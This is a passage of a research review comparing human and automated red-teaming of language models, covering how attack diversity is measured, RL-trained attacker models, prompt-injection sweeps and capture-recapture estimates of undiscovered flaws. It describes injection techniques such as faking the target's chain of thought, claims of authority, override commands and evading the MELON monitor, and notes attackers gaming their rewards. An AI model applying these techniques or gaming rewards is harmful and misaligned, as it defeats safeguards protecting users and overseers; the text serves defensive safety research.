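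Li and colleagues came closest to a matched comparison of people and token-level search, because they ran GCG and AutoPrompt against three of the defended models that people attacked, using the same requests. To make the comparison fair, researchers would have to limit both sides to single prompts, adapt the token-level search to each defence, give each side a comparable budget and several independent attempts, and publish the results for each request. If people and algorithms succeeded on the same share of requests but consistently on different ones, that would be better evidence of separate weaknesses than a higher success rate for either side.

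## How much of the space of possible attacks each search covers

A success rate measures how often an attacker breaks a model, not how many different ways it can be broken, so an attacker with one good trick can score as high as one with thirty. If people and machine search exploit the same weaknesses, the ranges of attacks they find should largely overlap. Checking this requires measuring how much of the space of possible attacks each one covers.

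A search with a higher success rate can cover less of the space of possible attacks. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites two such results on prompt injection. In one, a search that only refined promising attacks succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a search that only tried new attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81. In the other, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.8 Flash with an adaptive attacker that could use any technique, and the attacker succeeded in 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts. An attacker restricted to imitating the format of a conversation succeeded in 64%, so the unrestricted attacker had evidently left much of that technique unexplored.

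### What counts as a different attack

The measured coverage of a search depends on whether researchers count strings, topics, techniques or internal effects. If they count strings, every search appears to cover a negligible share of the space. GCG, for example, tests about one in 10^97 of the possible 20-token suffixes. Counting strings also treats two prompts that differ by a comma as two attacks. Counting topics measures what attackers ask for, so a single persona prompt attached to 500 different requests appears to cover much of the space.

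Counting techniques comes closer to what people usually mean by a new jailbreak, but someone has to list the techniques first. Damianakis and Psounis use PIAtlas, their own taxonomy of prompt injections. It has six classes, such as social engineering and obfuscation, which contain 34 techniques and 132 narrower sub-techniques. Only one of the 34 techniques covers meaningless strings, so they make up about 3% of the space when counted this way, even though nearly all possible strings are meaningless.

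The most relevant way to count attacks when comparing weaknesses is by their effects inside the model. A persona prompt and a suffix would count as one attack if both blocked refusal in the same way. But researchers would first have to learn what each attack does inside the model, and they have done this for only a few types of attack.

### How the measure changes the ranking

Researchers usually use embedding distance as a shortcut for estimating coverage. A separate model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar texts get similar lists. The average distance between the embeddings of an attacker's prompts serves as a measure of their diversity.

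This measure mostly detects differences in topic. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Pairs that shared both a harmful request and a strategy averaged 0.717. Changing the strategy lowered the average only to 0.649, while changing the request lowered it to 0.347.

Removing the part of an embedding that carries topic corrects for this. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the first for topic and the second for style. Prompt A is (3, 1). Prompt B is (−3, 1), with the same style as A but a different topic. Prompt C is (3, −1), with the same topic as A but a different style. The similarity is −0.8 for A and B and 0.8 for A and C, so A appears much closer to C. Without the first number, A and B are identical and C is their opposite. In real embeddings, topic is spread over many numbers, so researchers estimate the directions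 that carry it and remove those.

Song and colleagues calculated the average distance both ways for ten automated attackers on 520 harmful requests. The table shows four of them.

| Attacker | Distance with topic included | Rank | Distance with topic removed | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 0.408 | 1 | 0.259 | 3 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 0.406 | 2 | 0.193 | 8 |
| CoFiBreak | 0.372 | 5 (tied) | 0.363 | 1 |
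| ADV-LLM | 0.305 | 10 | 0.004 | 10 |

ADV-LLM's prompts were almost identical apart from their topics. The correction seems right for comparing techniques, but it also favours CoFiBreak, the attacker that Song and colleagues trained to increase this kind of distance.

Counting techniques can again reverse the ranking of attackers by variety. Damianakis and Psounis compared samples of 98 successful injections from each of several attackers. AutoDojo, in which a language model revises injections, used an average of 18.9 techniques per sample, compared with 16.5 for Climbing the Hill (CtH), an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. But AutoDojo's injections were less varied by average distance in embedding space, at 0.26 compared with 0.32 for CtH, even after the researchers masked each injection's goal.

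Both measures have biases that could contribute to this. An injection that combines five techniques gets five labels, so attackers that use many techniques in each text score well in a small sample. Embedding distance can rise when an attacker changes only the wording.

### Whether new attacks recombine old ones

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026), by Dabas and colleagues, proposes that new jailbreaks largely recombine skills from earlier ones. It uses dictionary learning, which looks for building blocks that can be combined to reproduce many examples, and lists 397 skills. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the paper found that, for a fixed amount of training data, models resisted unseen jailbreaks better when the data covered more skills.

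One would expect that result if unseen jailbreaks reuse old skills, although varied training could help for other reasons. The list itself is weaker evidence, because a long enough set of general descriptions will fit almost any prose, including a jailbreak that relies on a new skill.

Attacks found by machine search give the idea some support. Nasr and colleagues present their attacks as careful applications of existing ideas. They say that the injection disguised as an access check used a common technique. The evolutionary search wrote a more specific injection to get past MELON's second run, in which the agent only has to write a summary. This injection told automated systems to ignore it if they were summarising. The search had a description of MELON, so part of the idea for this injection came from the researchers.

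The best candidate for a new technique comes from GPT-Red, an attacker model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). It found a prompt injection that imitates the target's chain of thought, the working text that a reasoning model writes before it acts. The target treated the injected text as its own earlier reasoning and carried out the attacker's command.

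Impersonating a trusted source is an old technique, but this choice of source was new when GPT-Red found it. Whether the attack counts as a recombination depends on how specifically one describes it. A separate group of researchers discovered the same attack at about the same time, so GPT-Red's search was not the only way to find it.

Even if every readable attack is a recombination, the space to search is still large. The 132 sub-techniques in PIAtlas form 8,646 pairs and 374,660 sets of three, so a search could try every sub-technique by itself and still test almost none of the combinations.

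Recombination also doesn't describe token-level search well, because a GCG suffix or a Boundary Point Jailbreaking prefix is not an arrangement of rhetorical devices. In its review of earlier work, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) notes that people often miss unnatural but very effective inputs like these. It also lists human discoveries that automated methods don't readily produce, including multi-turn conversations, harmful requests phrased in the past tense, and requests split into pieces.

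### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

Attackers trained by reinforcement learning tend to cover only a small share of possible attacks, even among readable ones. Suppose fictional pretexts succeed 60% of the time and false procedures 50%. An attacker that uses them equally often succeeds 55% of the time, and one that uses only fiction succeeds 60%. An attacker rewarded only for success therefore learns to abandon false procedures. Training also reinforces whatever happens to work early on, so the attacker then seldom tries anything else.

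In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used attacker models about the size of GPT-3.5 to search for diverse attacks on GPT-4 Turbo. A language model first produced many different goals, each with its own test of success. The attacker then wrote a series of attacks for each goal, with its earlier attempts included in its input.

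For each attack after the first in a series, the reward was the product of three scores: success, difference from the most similar earlier attack, and brevity. Multiplying the scores stops the attacker from neglecting any of them. Ignoring brevity, an attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for difference gets a reward of 0.09, while one that scores 0.6 for both gets 0.36. Without the brevity score, the attacker could make its attacks look more diverse by padding its prompts with arbitrary text.

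The table shows the results for jailbreaks. Style diversity is the average distance after the researchers removed the directions associated with the attackers' goals.

| Training of the attacker | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, with one example in the prompt | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.05 | 96% |
| Added penalty for resembling earlier batches | 0.21 | 69% |
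| Varied goals, one attack at a time | 0.31 | 89% |
| Varied goals, series of attacks, reward for any difference | 0.38 | 86% |
| Varied goals, series of attacks, reward for difference in style | 0.48 | 79% |

The full method produced far more varied attacks than a reward for success alone, but its success rate was 17 percentage points lower. However, these success rates come from a general classifier for unsafe content. On tests for the specific goals, the attackers that wrote series of attacks succeeded only 3% of the time. They had learned to draw out unsafe text of some kind and largely ignored the goals. Beutel and colleagues also found that attacks from the method in the third row looked fairly uniform to a human reader, even though its diversity score was four times that of the success-only attacker.

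### Rewarding neglected strategies

CoFiBreak applies the same principle at two levels. It trains an attacker based on Llama 3.1 8B to write whole conversations, and compares groups of attacks on the same request. A judge labels the strategies in each turn, and an attack earns more for using strategies that the rest of the group neglects. For an attack with only one strategy, this reward is

−ln(share of that strategy in the group)

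If fiction makes up 80% of a group's strategies and appeals to authority 20%, an attack that uses only fiction earns a reward of 0.22 and one that uses only authority earns 1.61. A second reward favours attacks whose embeddings, with the topic removed, are far from those of other attacks. This discourages the attacker from reusing the same persona or output format across different strategies.

An attack earns either reward only if it works well enough. When Song and colleagues removed this condition in a test on 30 requests, diversity rose from 0.259 to 0.321, but success on the first attempt fell from 66.7% to 41.3%. The attacker had learned to produce more failed attacks, which are easier to vary.

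With the condition in place, attacks became more varied with little loss of effectiveness. Given ten attempts per request against Llama 3.1 8B, CoFiBreak succeeded on 98.8% of requests and SEMA, a similar attacker rewarded only for effectiveness, succeeded on 97.1%. CoFiBreak's diversity score was about twice SEMA's.

Song and colleagues also counted strategies in successful attacks on three commercial models, using the 397 skills from *Adversarial Déjà Vu*. An attacker with more successes will tend to show more strategies, so they compared equal numbers of successes. CoFiBreak used 1.6 times as many strategies as SEMA on Claude Opus 4.6, 1.9 times as many on GPT-5 mini and 2.0 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The most common successful strategy was fictional framing on GPT-5 mini and requests for step-by-step instructions on the other two models. Testing with only one of these strategies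 could seriously underestimate how vulnerable some of the models are.

OpenAI used this variation between targets to keep GPT-Red from repeating itself. In early experiments with a single target model, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training it against many targets with different strengths encouraged it to look for the weaknesses of each. In one experiment with nine targets, attacks found on one often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt to each target.

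### Working through a list of techniques

AutoPI produces varied attacks without training an attacker. For each scenario, it asks a language model to write one injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques in PIAtlas, then rewrites each failure up to three times using a judge's comments. It also tries one standard injection first, so it makes at most 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts per scenario.

Damianakis and Psounis tested it on 949 AgentDojo scenarios with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. They also ran a version that skips the list and repeatedly rewrites AgentDojo's standard human-written injection. PIMiner, another rival, uses a library of strategies that it collects before the attack. The success rates in the table compare the rivals with the full sweep at about the same amount of computation, but the technique counts include some longer runs.

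| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques in all successes | Techniques in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CtH | 84.1% | 21 of 34 | 16.5 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the human injection | 68.2% | 20 of 34 | 14.9 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 | 20.4 |
| AutoPI, sweeping the list | 42.9% | 31 of 34 | 22.9 |

CtH broke about twice as many scenarios as the sweep but used a much narrower range of attacks. More than 99% of its successful injections included a claim of authority.

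The comparison favours AutoPI in one respect, because AutoPI writes its injections from the same list that the researchers used to count techniques. They tried to limit this bias by having another model label every successful injection without being told which attacker wrote it. AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to 2.5 when the two are compared at equal numbers of successes. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, no attacker succeeded in more than six of 97 scenarios, which is too few to rank their coverage with confidence.

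### Filling in the human region or leaving it

These attackers mostly explore the kinds of attacks people already try. AutoPI is limited to a published list of techniques, and CoFiBreak's reward uses a set of strategies that stays fixed during training. GPT-Red has more freedom, but its jailbreak training rejected attacks that did not resemble plausible user conversations. Even a very diverse search can't discover adversarial suffixes under that rule.

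There is some evidence that GPT-Red covers much of what people find in this region. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which then resisted every human-written injection in a set from a 2025 competition. But nobody had adapted those injections to GPT-5.6, and the model had also had much other safety training.

GPT-Red also found more successful attacks than people did in the competition's scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the target. People had chosen those scenarios in advance, so GPT-Red only had to fill in the attack. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red's search does not cover.

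### More capable attackers

Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, using PAIR, TAP and two other methods that imitate human tactics. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its general capability, measured by its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The link was strongest for the social-science questions, and the researchers suggest that persuasion may partly explain this.

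For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two models' scores, which they defined as

gap = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

where a and t are the attacker's and the target's scores as fractions. Their median trend gives the success rate s as

ln(s / (1 − s)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

For a human attacker with an assumed score of 0.898, the formula gives a success rate of 31% against a target with the same score and 11% against a target with a score of 0.95. If this trend holds, people will become less effective attackers as models improve.

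The forecast assumes that human attackers have fixed ability, but people learn from one another and can use the new models themselves. The formula also leaves out specialised training. OpenAI trained GPT-Red starting from GPT-5.5, and on ten data-theft tasks the two did about equally well at first. GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder tasks, while GPT-Red kept making progress.

An attacker can succeed more often without covering more of the space, because it may just carry out the same tactics more convincingly. GPT-Red's development suggests that both success and coverage can improve. Early in training, it relied on blunt commands to ignore previous instructions, and attacks such as the false chain of thought emerged only later. More capable attackers may therefore find readable techniques that weaker ones miss, and these results don't suggest that they would start writing unreadable text.

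### Human templates as a starting point

Hybrid attacks combine human and machine work, usually by starting a search from a human template or placing machine-found text inside one. AutoPI's experiments show how much a good starting point can help. The human injection broke 10.4% of the AgentDojo scenarios on the first attempt, and up to 528 rewrites raised the total to 67.0%. Trying the list with the same number of attempts broke 42.9%.

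The advantage disappeared on a second benchmark of 41 scenarios, for which nobody had tailored the injection. The unchanged injection broke none of them, rewriting it broke 12, and the sweep broke 14. A human template seems to help most when its author knew the kind of target.

Rewriting the human injection also keeps the search close to where it started. On AgentDojo, 99% of the successful rewrites retained at least one technique from the original. Yet the rewrites and the sweep together broke 70.6% of scenarios, which means that the rewrites also broke about 94% of the scenarios that the sweep did. Different techniques therefore don't necessarily reveal different vulnerable scenarios.

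A hybrid attack can do better than either of its parts even when both parts exploit the same weakness. Suppose a model refuses a request unless something weakens its refusal signal by 10 units. A template that weakens the signal by 6 units fails, and so does a suffix that weakens it by 5, but together they weaken it by 11 and succeed. To show that the parts exploit different weaknesses, researchers would have to repair one weakness and show that the template loses its effect while the suffix keeps its own, or the reverse.

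### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and checking how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same method, capture-recapture, could in principle estimate how many flaws a model has. Suppose people find 40 flaws, machine search finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The search found 12 of the people's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all flaws, its 30 flaws imply a total of

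40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different flaws, so 42 would remain undiscovered.

The calculation assumes that whether one method finds a flaw doesn't affect the chance that the other finds it. The table gives two invented cases that break this assumption but produce the same counts.

| Case | Type of flaw | Actual number | Found by people | Found by search | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
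| Some flaws are easy for both | Easy | 15 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| | Hard | 140 | 28 | 20 | 4 |
| Each side has a speciality | Open to readable text | 40 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| | Open to noise | 40 | 8 | 20 | 4 |

In the first case there are 155 flaws, so the estimate of 100 is too low. Both sides find most of the easy flaws, and the large overlap makes the lists look more complete than they are. In the second case there are 80 flaws, so the estimate is too high. Each side concentrates on flaws that the other tends to miss, and the small overlap makes the number of undiscovered flaws look larger than it is. If the two sides found no flaws in common, the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate.

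Real searches probably have both problems. Public tricks are easy for everyone to find, and attacker models learn human tactics from their instructions and training data, which increases the overlap. Token-level search and hand-written personas are specialised, which reduces the overlap.

The estimate depends just as much on what is counted. In the AgentDojo contest, people broke all 29 shared scenarios and the evolutionary search broke 20 of them, so the formula gives 29 × 20 / 20 = 29, which is just the number of scenarios the organisers chose. AutoPI's two strategies used 20 and 31 techniques, 19 of them shared, which gives an estimate of about 33, close to the 34 techniques on the list.

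A useful estimate of coverage would need a way to count distinct attacks that doesn't depend on a preset benchmark or taxonomy. One possibility is to treat two attacks as exploiting the same flaw if a single repair to the model stops both, provided the repair doesn't simply make the model refuse more requests of every kind.
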